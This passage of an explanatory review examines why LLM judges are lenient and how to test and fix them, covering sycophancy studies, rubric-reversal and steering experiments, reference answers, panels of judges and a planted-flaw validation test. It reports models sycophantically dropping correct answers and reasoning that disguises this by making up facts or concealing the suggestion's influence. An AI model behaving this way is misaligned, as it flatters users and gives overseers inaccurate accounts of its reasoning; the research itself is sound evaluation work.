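Whether these results apply to judges may depend on the kind of pressure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. They measured how far a suggestion moves a model separately from how firmly the model held its answer. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one:

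gap = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion.

A suggestion can change a model's answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a suggestion pushes two models by 2. The model with an original gap of 3 keeps its answer, while the one with a gap of 1 changes it. Counting changed answers would make the first model look more resistant, although the suggestion influenced both equally.

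Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable person's. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected afterwards without giving a reason. Every version with further training gave way to such objections more often than its base model did. (The base models that Yang and colleagues tested abandoned most of their correct answers, but under stronger challenges.)

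The senior underwriter's approval in the loan example is a claim in the prompt, so a judge's deference to it could come from pretraining. A tendency to back down when someone disputes a finished verdict could come from later training stages. This is an inference, because none of these studies used the models as judges.

There is causal evidence that preference training affects how chat models respond when challenged. Its role in making judges lenient is still conjecture, as are Keeman and Keeman's argument about disposition and Dussert's explanation of why models default to "true".

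There is causal evidence that a judge's rubric can make other models more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with a judge's scores as the reward. When the rubric emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than when the rubric suppressed them. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

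### High numbers or the rubric?

A judge might write 5 because it thinks a text is excellent or because it tends to write high numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the scale, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent" while the criteria stayed the same. On a five-point scale, they converted the reversed scores back with

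converted score = 6 − reversed score.

Here is what three invented judges might do with the loan explanation, which deserves a 2 for correctness:

| Judge | Number written when 5 is best | Number written when 1 is best | Second score, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rubric and judges well | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Follows the rubric but overrates the text | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Always writes 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

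The second and third judges are indistinguishable on the ordinary scale. Reversing it separates them, because only the third judge's converted score changes.

Judges also vary when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues repeated the ordinary test and subtracted:

deficit = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary and a reversed run.

They tested four open-weight and three proprietary judges on five benchmarks. The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations. These are some of the results for news summaries:

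| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score after reversal | Deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (open-weight) | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open-weight) | 78% | 71% | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (open-weight) | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini (proprietary) | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 (proprietary) | 86% | 82% | 4 |

The numbering clearly affects scores, but a habit of writing high numbers can't explain most of them. If a judge wrote 4 or 5 regardless of the rubric, its converted scores would be 2 or 1, so its agreement after reversal would be zero. Even GPT-4o-mini, which had the largest deficit in this test, gave the same converted score 65% of the time.

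The deficit also doesn't show that judges are biased toward high numbers. A judge might sometimes apply the usual convention that 5 is best, despite the reversal. It would then give a good summary 5 and a poor one 1, so after conversion the good summary would score too low and the poor one too high. A bias toward high numbers would instead lower both converted scores. Kim and colleagues measure how often scores disagree after reversal, but not whether they rise or fall, so their results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

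The effect tended to be smallest for criteria that a judge can check against a source, such as whether a summary is consistent with the article, and was usually larger for coherence and relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges follow a rubric more closely when they have something definite to check.

*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also changed the numbers, using five-point scales that ran from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7, and reports that the choice of range biases judges. Because both studies changed the numbers experimentally, they provide causal evidence that numbering influences scores. The idea that numbering makes judges lenient is still conjecture, and neither study focused on explanations.

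### What happens inside a judge when it notices an error

Each layer of a language model produces lists of numbers called activations as the model processes text. Researchers can record an open-weight judge's activations, or change them and see whether the score it gives changes.

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, did this with Themis and Prometheus, two small open-weight models trained to judge text. They used pairs of news summaries, one clean and one with a single planted error, such as a wrong name or tense. While the judge processed the damaged summary, they replaced some of its activations with those from the clean one. The effect of each replacement is

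effect = (patched result − damaged result) / (clean result − damaged result).

Suppose the clean summary gets a 4 and the damaged one a 2. If copying activations at one point raises the damaged summary's rating to 3.5, the effect is (3.5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.75, which means this point carries much of the information about the error.

In roughly the first half of their 32 layers, both judges compared the error with its context and passed the result to the position where the rating would appear. Later layers turned this information into a rating, which became readable at about layer 25 or 26. Llama-3-8B, which Themis was trained from, already had a similar process, but its rating changed for only about 39% of pairs. Training as a judge seems to have strengthened an existing ability.

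The researchers also found that Prometheus leaned towards 5 before its rating settled, and that later layers never fully suppressed this lean. This is the most direct internal sign in any of these studies of a habitual preference for one number. It may help explain why Prometheus did no better than guessing in the tests by Girrbach and colleagues, although nobody has tested that connection.

Vasava and Jiang's evidence is causal, but they analysed only pairs for which the error changed the rating. Their results therefore explain how a judge lowers a score after detecting an error, but not why a judge approves a text whose error has no effect on its score.

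### Better information than the verdict shows

If a judge approves a flawed text, its activations might still contain information about the flaw. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for such information with probes, which are small classifiers that learn from labelled examples to predict human preferences from a judge's activations. The judge itself doesn't change. These are the average results for 50 open-weight judges on four sets of paired answers:

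| Benchmark | Verdict agrees with people | Probe agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 54.5% | 54.8% |

The adversarial part of LLMBar consists of pairs in which the worse answer looks better. On these pairs, the judges' verdicts were less accurate than guessing, but the probe did well. Part of its success came from superficial features, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. So the judges' activations contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

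On JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, the probe added almost no information beyond the verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested judges that score one response at a time against a rubric, the usual format for judging explanations. The probe gave no advantage there on two sets of responses in Indian languages, each with 80 human scores. Probes did help with single answers in the study by Girrbach and colleagues, so the benefit depends on the task and perhaps on how poorly a judge's scores reflect its internal representations.

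Inability to detect errors remains a plausible cause of leniency on difficult explanations. These results don't prove it, because a small probe can miss information that is present in a more complicated form. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't establish whether the judges on LLMBar used the information that the probe found, so those probe results are correlational.

The experiments on 41 judges provide causal evidence, but more about bias than about error detection. Switching off a few components linked to position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while switching off random ones reduced it by about 3%. Removing the internal signal for length eliminated the judges' length bias but left their agreement with people unchanged, so a judge can lose a bias without getting better at recognising quality.

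### Noticing a flaw but giving it little weight

A judge might also notice an error and treat it as unimportant. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges compare pairs of responses on 87 separate qualities and choose an overall winner. They then estimated how much each quality counted towards each judge's choices. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of single qualities. (This figure covers 19 of the judges and leaves out comparisons where a judge's answer changed with the order of the responses.)

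The estimated weights differed between judges. Gemma-4-31B, for example, weighted instruction-following more heavily than correctness. Such a judge could detect the false sentence in the loan explanation and still give the explanation a high overall rating.

Despite the high average agreement, judges disagreed about the qualities that matter most for explanations. When they chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Judges therefore differ in which qualities they detect as well as in how they weigh them. The weights are correlational, so they summarise a judge's choices without showing how it made them. The responses were also answers to general queries.

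### Steering a judge's scores

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges answers to 4,500 questions and added irrelevant cues, such as a claim that most reviewers had found the answer helpful or unhelpful. Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score, by 0.85 points out of 10 for the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.36 for the proprietary GPT-4.1. Favourable cues raised these two judges' averages by only 0.24 and 0.02, excluding two kinds of favourable cue that tended to lower scores. Telling Llama-3.1-8B that 92% of reviewers had found an answer helpful lowered its score by almost half a point.

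This counts against the idea that judges are simply agreeable, since we'd expect an agreeable judge to respond readily to praise. A strict prompt had lowered the average score to about 5.5, so a lack of room for higher scores can't explain the result either.

To examine the cause, Xu and colleagues compared the activations of three open-weight judges with and without each cue. The typical difference gives a direction, v, which they could add to the activations h at one layer:

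new h = h + αv.

Adding the direction (positive α) imitates the cue, and subtracting it (negative α) counteracts the cue. With unfavourable cues, adding the direction lowered the scores of unaltered answers, and subtracting it returned the scores of answers with the cue nearly to normal. A random direction of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. A direction from a different cue had an intermediate effect, which suggests that the cues act through partly shared activity.

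The activations also helped predict when a cue would lower a judge's score. On three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find the directions, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text.

This is good causal evidence that a particular pattern of activity can change scores. Xu and colleagues claim only that the pattern is sufficient to change them. The cue might normally act through other activity as well, and they tuned α to produce a large effect. The experiment also used cues such as reviewers' opinions, so it is more relevant to deference than to unconditional praise.

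### Reasons written after the decision

A rationale written after the scores can't have caused them, but it is less clear whether reasoning written first affects them. Vasava and Jiang's judges gave ratings without writing any reasons, so a judge that writes its reasons first might only be justifying a rating it has already chosen.

The closest evidence comes from question answering. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, gave six models questions with a wrong suggestion from the user or from a professor. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The table shows how often four of them dropped an answer that had been correct without the suggestion and adopted the suggested one:

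| Model | User's suggestion, direct answer | User's suggestion, with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, direct answer | Professor's suggestion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (open-weight) | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (open-weight) | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B (open-weight) | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (proprietary) | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

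Asking for reasoning reduced sycophancy in all of the six models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is causal evidence that asking for reasoning changes answers, so the reasoning itself probably affects them.

Reasoning can also disguise sycophancy. When the three open-weight models adopted a wrong suggestion on questions with a correct answer, they most often argued for another answer, or for none, and then switched abruptly to the suggested one. Less often, they made up facts or miscalculated. On questions of opinion, they tended to give only the advantages of the suggested option. When reasoning led a model away from the suggestion, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion, so a reader couldn't tell that it had ever influenced the model.

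Feng, Chen and colleagues then read the activations of the open-weight models at ten points during the reasoning. The models already leaned towards the suggested answer at the start, but the lean grew or shrank as the text continued. The researchers conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't fixed beforehand. However, they sorted the cases by final answer. Any case that ends with the suggested answer must lean towards it by the end, so some of the change is built into the comparison. They also read the activations without altering them, so this part of the evidence is correlational.

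The claim that judges decide first and rationalise later is therefore conjecture whenever the rationale comes before the score. Researchers could test it by replacing a judge's finished rationale with one that identifies a real flaw, then letting the judge write its score. If the score stayed the same, the judge probably did not rely on the written rationale.

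## Trials of remedies

A judge that can't find an error needs more information, which reference answers supply, or more skill, which reasoning and training aim to improve. A judge that finds the error and approves the text anyway needs a stricter standard, which a panel applies when its members can veto an approval. Most trials of these remedies measure only verdicts, so they provide little evidence about confabulation.

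### Reference answers

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They first checked what each judge knew about the task, then added a reference answer to the prompt and varied its position. Without a reference, the judges gave wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and human annotators generally agreed with the changes.

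*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured the effect of reference information on two open-weight judges and a proprietary one. It used 755 questions about solar cells whose numerical answers a program can compute from a database of experiments. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B wrote 4,530 responses, about 20% of which were correct. Each judge saw the responses with the computed answer, with the material the answering system had retrieved, or with only the question.

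| Judge | Wrong answers approved: key / retrieved material / nothing | Right answers rejected: key / retrieved material / nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (open-weight) | 17% / 26% / 58% | 7% / 45% / 22% |
| Qwen3-14B (open-weight) | 10% / 30% / 46% | 17% / 41% / 41% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (proprietary) | 0.1% / 9% / 11% | 2% / 33% / 31% |

The answer key reduced both false approvals and false rejections for all three judges. Retrieved passages were a poor substitute. They more than halved Qwen3-8B's false approvals but doubled its false rejections, so much of the change came from stricter judging. The answer to many questions was something like a median over hundreds of experiments, and eight passages are not enough to check that.

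Without the key, both Qwen judges gave first place to the system that answered from memory. That system was right 4.2% of the time, and Qwen3-8B approved 91% of its wrong answers.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that references matter so much because a judge without one must in effect answer the question itself and compare answers. Suppose a judge answers 40% of four-option questions correctly, spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, and approves only answers that match its own. It will approve 40% of right answers and 60% / 3 = 20% of wrong ones. With free-form answers, there are so many ways to be wrong that its false approvals would fall towards zero.

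A judge that simply didn't know the answers would therefore be too strict. The Qwen judges approved about half of the wrong answers, so they must have approved answers they couldn't confirm or made the same mistakes as the writer. Shared mistakes are plausible because a Qwen model wrote every answer.

### References that conflict with what the judge believes

A judge may also ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told 13 judges to grade answers against a supplied reference, then swapped the reference for a wrong one. Each question had two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the swapped one. A judge that followed its instructions would approve whichever answer matched the reference in front of it. These are the results for science questions when the swapped reference was of the same type as the original,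 such as one person's name for another's:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (open-weight) | 96% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open-weight) | 93% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B (open-weight) | 99% | 49% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version (open-weight) | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 99% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (proprietary) | 98% | 95% |

Most of the errors were rejections of answers that matched the swapped reference. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%, so Llama, at 36%, must also have approved at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference. On questions mostly about people, the same swap lowered Llama's score by only 13.5 points.

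These results are compatible with those of Kranti and Vajjala. A reference helps a judge that can't answer correctly without it, but a judge with a confident answer of its own may overrule a reference that contradicts it. Lee and colleagues found that the drop nearly disappeared when the swapped reference matched the judge's own answer. The drop was also smaller for facts that change quickly, where models' own answers tend to be less firm.

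Other judges follow a wrong reference closely. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, that check the values a model passes to a software tool. When the researchers replaced the reference value with a wrong one, acceptance of right values fell by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points. The judges presumably had not learned these values in training, because the values depend on a particular conversation.

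However, prior ability doesn't always protect a judge from being misled. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), graders including Gemini and Claude, without a solution to consult, marked physics answers much as people did. When given a deliberately false solution, they gave some correct answers almost no marks. Perhaps judges are harder to mislead about facts they have memorised than about results they have to work out.

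For example, if a lender raised its debt limit from 40% to 50% but forgot to update the reference, the judge might apply the old limit. Even if the lender updated the reference, the judge might apply a limit it had learned in training.

### When many answers are acceptable

References are of limited use in judging explanations because explanations rarely have one correct wording. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy on 500 pairs was 0.65 without help, 0.85 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.92 with a reference answer. In the same study, the judge flagged more correct sentences as errors when it had a reference summary to compare other summaries with. This effect is uncertain because it was significant under only one of two scoring methods (p = 0.047 and p = 0.133). The paper concludes that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable and harms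 when it is one of many acceptable answers.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found a similar difference between tasks. A reference raised the accuracy of a small judge, Kev-4B, to 88% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. On a test of following precise instructions, the judge's accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

Judgments made against reference answers also tend to be too strict. Among 624 answers judged this way in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), 5 verdicts were too lenient and 66 were too strict, mostly because the references were incomplete. A verdict of "correct" is therefore good evidence, and more reliable than a verdict of "incorrect".

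For the loan explanation, the policy, the facts and a checklist of the grounds for denial are probably a safer reference than one model explanation. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared the two kinds of reference on explanations.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Some models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can switch this "thinking" mode on or off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the two modes in small Qwen3 judges on RewardBench, a set of paired answers. They showed each pair in both orders and also tried several remedies with thinking switched off. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

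| Method | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95% | 60% | 84% | 77% | 1× |
| Seven worked examples | 94% | 69% | 92% | 79% | 8.2× |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 70% | 90% | 86% | 1.4× |
| Rubric | 93% | 69% | 95% | 79% | 1.3× |
| Thinking | 96% | 79% | 88% | 96% | 1.8× |

Thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points, more than twice the gain from seven worked examples, and used less than a quarter of the computation. On safety, however, the rubric did better than thinking. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that judging safety means applying a specific policy, which a rubric can spell out. Checking a lender's denial against its rules is a similar task, so a judge of explanations may need both a rubric and reasoning.

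The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worse than guessing on hard chat (47%) and safety (48%), even with thinking. With a rubric, its safety accuracy was still worse than guessing, at 44%, although Jayarao and colleagues describe the rubric's advantage on safety as holding across model sizes.

Thinking also reduced deference somewhat. When the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the 4-billion-parameter judge's verdicts were 87% consistent without thinking and 92% with it. But every test compared two answers, so the results don't show whether thinking stops a judge from praising everything. The study also didn't check whether the judge's reasons were true.

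Asking an ordinary model to think step by step is a less reliable remedy. Bavaresco (2025) found that it did not consistently improve agreement with people across many judging tasks. With swapped references, it often made GPT-4o worse. On the science questions above, GPT-4o's loss of accuracy grew from 49 to 66 points, which Lee and colleagues attribute to reasoning that reinforced the judge's own beliefs. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B lost only 14 points, compared with 49 for the ordinary version. Training a model to reason may therefore matter more than instructing it to. The protocol against rationalisation also puts evidence before the verdict, but most results in its trial were ties.

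### Training on altered pairs

Training can teach a judge where to draw the line between a pass and a fail. Ordinary training examples make this hard to learn, because a good explanation of one case and a bad explanation of another differ in many ways at once. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, made the difference explicit in four steps:

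1. Take a response with a known verdict on one criterion.
2. Have a second model (DeepSeek-V3.2) write a version that deserves the opposite verdict but otherwise stays as close as possible to the original.
3. Have a third model (DeepSeek-R1) compare the two versions in both orders, and keep the pair only if it confirms the intended verdict both times.
4. Train the judge both to score single responses and to say which version in each pair meets the criterion.

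In the loan example, the altered version might add that the applicant must also reduce debt payments to 40% of income. The judge would learn that this one addition turns a failing explanation into a passing one. After training, it scores one text at a time.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B separately for each of six criteria, including hallucination and correctness. They report macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores on passes and fails, so a judge that passed everything could not score above 50%.

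| Qwen3-8B judge | Average macro-F1 | Hallucination | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.5 | 88.7 | 78.5 |
| Trained on single responses | 87.9 | 94.9 | 94.5 |
| Trained on pairs only | 75.9 | 90.8 | 81.6 |
| Trained on both | 90.4 | 99.6 | 97.7 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, which added 13.4 points. The altered pairs added another 2.5 and helped on all six criteria. The trained judge also beat the proprietary Gemini 3.6 Flash, which averaged 78.6, but Gemini had no training examples from these datasets. The comparison shows the value of specialising a small model for a known task, but not how the trained judge would do on a new one. Even the specially trained aipsy judge missed half of the failures in its own domain.

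This method may leave confabulation untouched or even encourage it. The researchers trained the judge to write a rationale before each verdict, and they kept its own rationales for training whenever the verdict was right. A rationale that relied on an invented claim would have passed this filter if it led to the right verdict. Checking each rationale's claims before training would be a natural addition, but nobody has reported trying it.

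### Why nine judges can be worth two votes

An obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to use several. Suppose three judges each approve 30% of flawed explanations. All three will approve the same flawed explanation 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time, the same as a single judge, if they always make the same mistakes.

Real panels fall in between. Let φ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If a single vote has variance σ², the average of k votes has variance

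σ² × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k.

The average of n independent votes has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families, four of them proprietary. The main task was to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

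| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between statements, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between statements, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation of events | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single judge on the first task, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, matched the panel, and the best single judge on each of the other tasks beat it. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

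Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous statements, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the panel was worth no more on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

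*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that, for grading against a rubric, the median of three judges never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. A panel still protects against choosing a bad judge, because a user can't identify the best one without some correct answers to check against.

Newer and better judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation among them was 0.21, making the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

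Mixing open-weight and proprietary judges raised the number of effective votes to 3.8 but didn't always raise accuracy. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, the mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong proprietary judges. The number of effective votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap, and a panel of independent but poor judges can still be wrong.

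### Vetoes and unanimous panels

A majority vote does little to correct leniency when most of the judges are lenient. In their study of feedback on students' programs, Jain and colleagues instead proposed a minority veto, in which a few objections are enough to reject a text. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a page by AICET, the Singapore research centre behind the project, reports that a majority vote reduced the largest error in estimating how much of a model's feedback was valid from 17.6 percentage points to 14.8. Letting any four of the 14 judges veto reduced it to 2.8, and correcting the estimate with some human labels reduced it to 1.2. These figures cover only the overall share of valid feedback, which can be accurate even when individual judgments are wrong, because mistakes can cancel out.

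Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested panels of judges that accepted a database query only if every judge approved it. Six open-weight models wrote queries for 82 tasks, and the same six models judged them in every possible combination. Some single judges approved nearly all of the correct queries but also over 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five approved few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones.

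Adding a judge to a panel that must be unanimous can only reduce approvals, so false approvals are bound to fall somewhat. A better test is the percentage of correct queries a panel approves minus the percentage of wrong ones it approves. This difference was just under 40 points for the best single judge, and only slightly larger for the best pairs and trios. The panels were mostly stricter rather than better at telling correct queries from wrong ones. Panels that included the weaker query writers tended to do worse. Most of the six models solved nearly all of the tasks, so there were probably few wrong queries to judge.

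### When to check an approval against sources

A panel that agrees can still be wrong, and sending only disagreements to a person or a second check will miss those cases. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, tested this with three open-weight judges of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They took true factual claims and planted an error in a copy of each. The table shows the results for altered numbers, with trusted evidence as the source:

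| Policy | False claims approved | True claims approved | Judge calls with a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no sources | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Approve only if unanimous | 20.1% | 27.3% | 0 |
| Check disagreements | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Check every majority approval | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check everything | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking every approval eliminated the false ones with half the work of checking everything. It couldn't recover the 42% of true claims that the panel had rejected. The perfect results also depend on ideal sources. With a simple search engine on scientific claims, false approvals fell from 21% to about 2%, but approvals of true claims fell from 60% to about 30%.

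Zhou and Lin also propose a rule for deciding whether these checks are necessary. The user plants errors in the material the panel judges and measures how often the judges miss the same ones. If the judges' errors correlate above 0.15 and unanimous false approvals are at least 50% more common than expected by chance, every approval needs a source check. Passing this test doesn't establish that a panel is safe. Using larger judges didn't solve the problem either. A panel with 27 to 72 billion parameters per judge unanimously approved 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the small panel.

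Source checks made the panel worse at rejecting false claims that contradicted themselves. It approved 1.3% of them without sources and 13.8% when it judged every claim against a source, perhaps because it checked for agreement with the source and missed the contradiction. A judge of explanations should therefore check the reasoning and the facts separately.

### A test to run before trusting a judge

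A user can combine these methods to test a particular judge on a particular kind of explanation. Bavaresco recommends validating judges against human labels for the task at hand, and Kranti and Vajjala recommend calibrating a judge on a sample with references before using it without them. Planting flaws in explanations takes less work and also provides known answers to check the judge against.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, gives its three open-weight judges the correct solution to each case, the correct solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that scores all three highly is responding to fluent legal writing. The table adapts this test to the loan denial and adds checks for the other failures.

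| Step | In the loan example | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Submit known controls | A correct explanation, one written for another applicant, and a restatement of the facts | In use for legal essays in *GPBam*; inferred for explanations of decisions |
| 2. Plant one flaw in each copy | Omit the debt limit, change 14 months to 40, or promise approval | Tested on factual claims, summaries and short explanations |
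| 3. Score each criterion in a separate call | Scrambling the sentences should lower clarity but not correctness | Separate calls tested on essays; inferred for explanations |
| 4. Add an irrelevant opinion | Say that an underwriter approves, then that the underwriter objects | Similar cues tested on other texts; inferred for explanations |
| 5. See whether the rationale names the planted flaw | It should mention the missing debt limit | Tested on pairs of short explanations |
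| 6. Check the rationale claim by claim | Search the explanation for the phone number | Tested on ordinary answers; inferred for rationales |

No study has run all six steps on one judge, so the value of the combination is also an inference.

For each criterion, the user should report the share of flawed explanations the judge approved and the share of sound ones it rejected. The test should use exactly the prompt the judge will receive in practice, since asking for a score alone can change the judge's accuracy. Having the judge write its own rubric does not replace this test.

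The number of planted flaws limits what the user can conclude. If a judge catches all n of them, the highest false approval rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is 14% with 20 flaws and 5% with 60. The calculation applies to each kind of flaw separately, so 60 flaws of six kinds leave considerable doubt about each kind.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the mistakes a model makes by itself, so the sample should include some real flawed explanations that a person has identified. A judge can pass the test and still fail later if the kind of error changes. Zhou and Lin took a panel that their rule had cleared on self-contradictory claims and replaced those claims with ones that had altered numbers. The panel approved 43% of the false claims. The user should repeat the test whenever the judge, the prompt, the rules or the model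 that writes the explanations changes.
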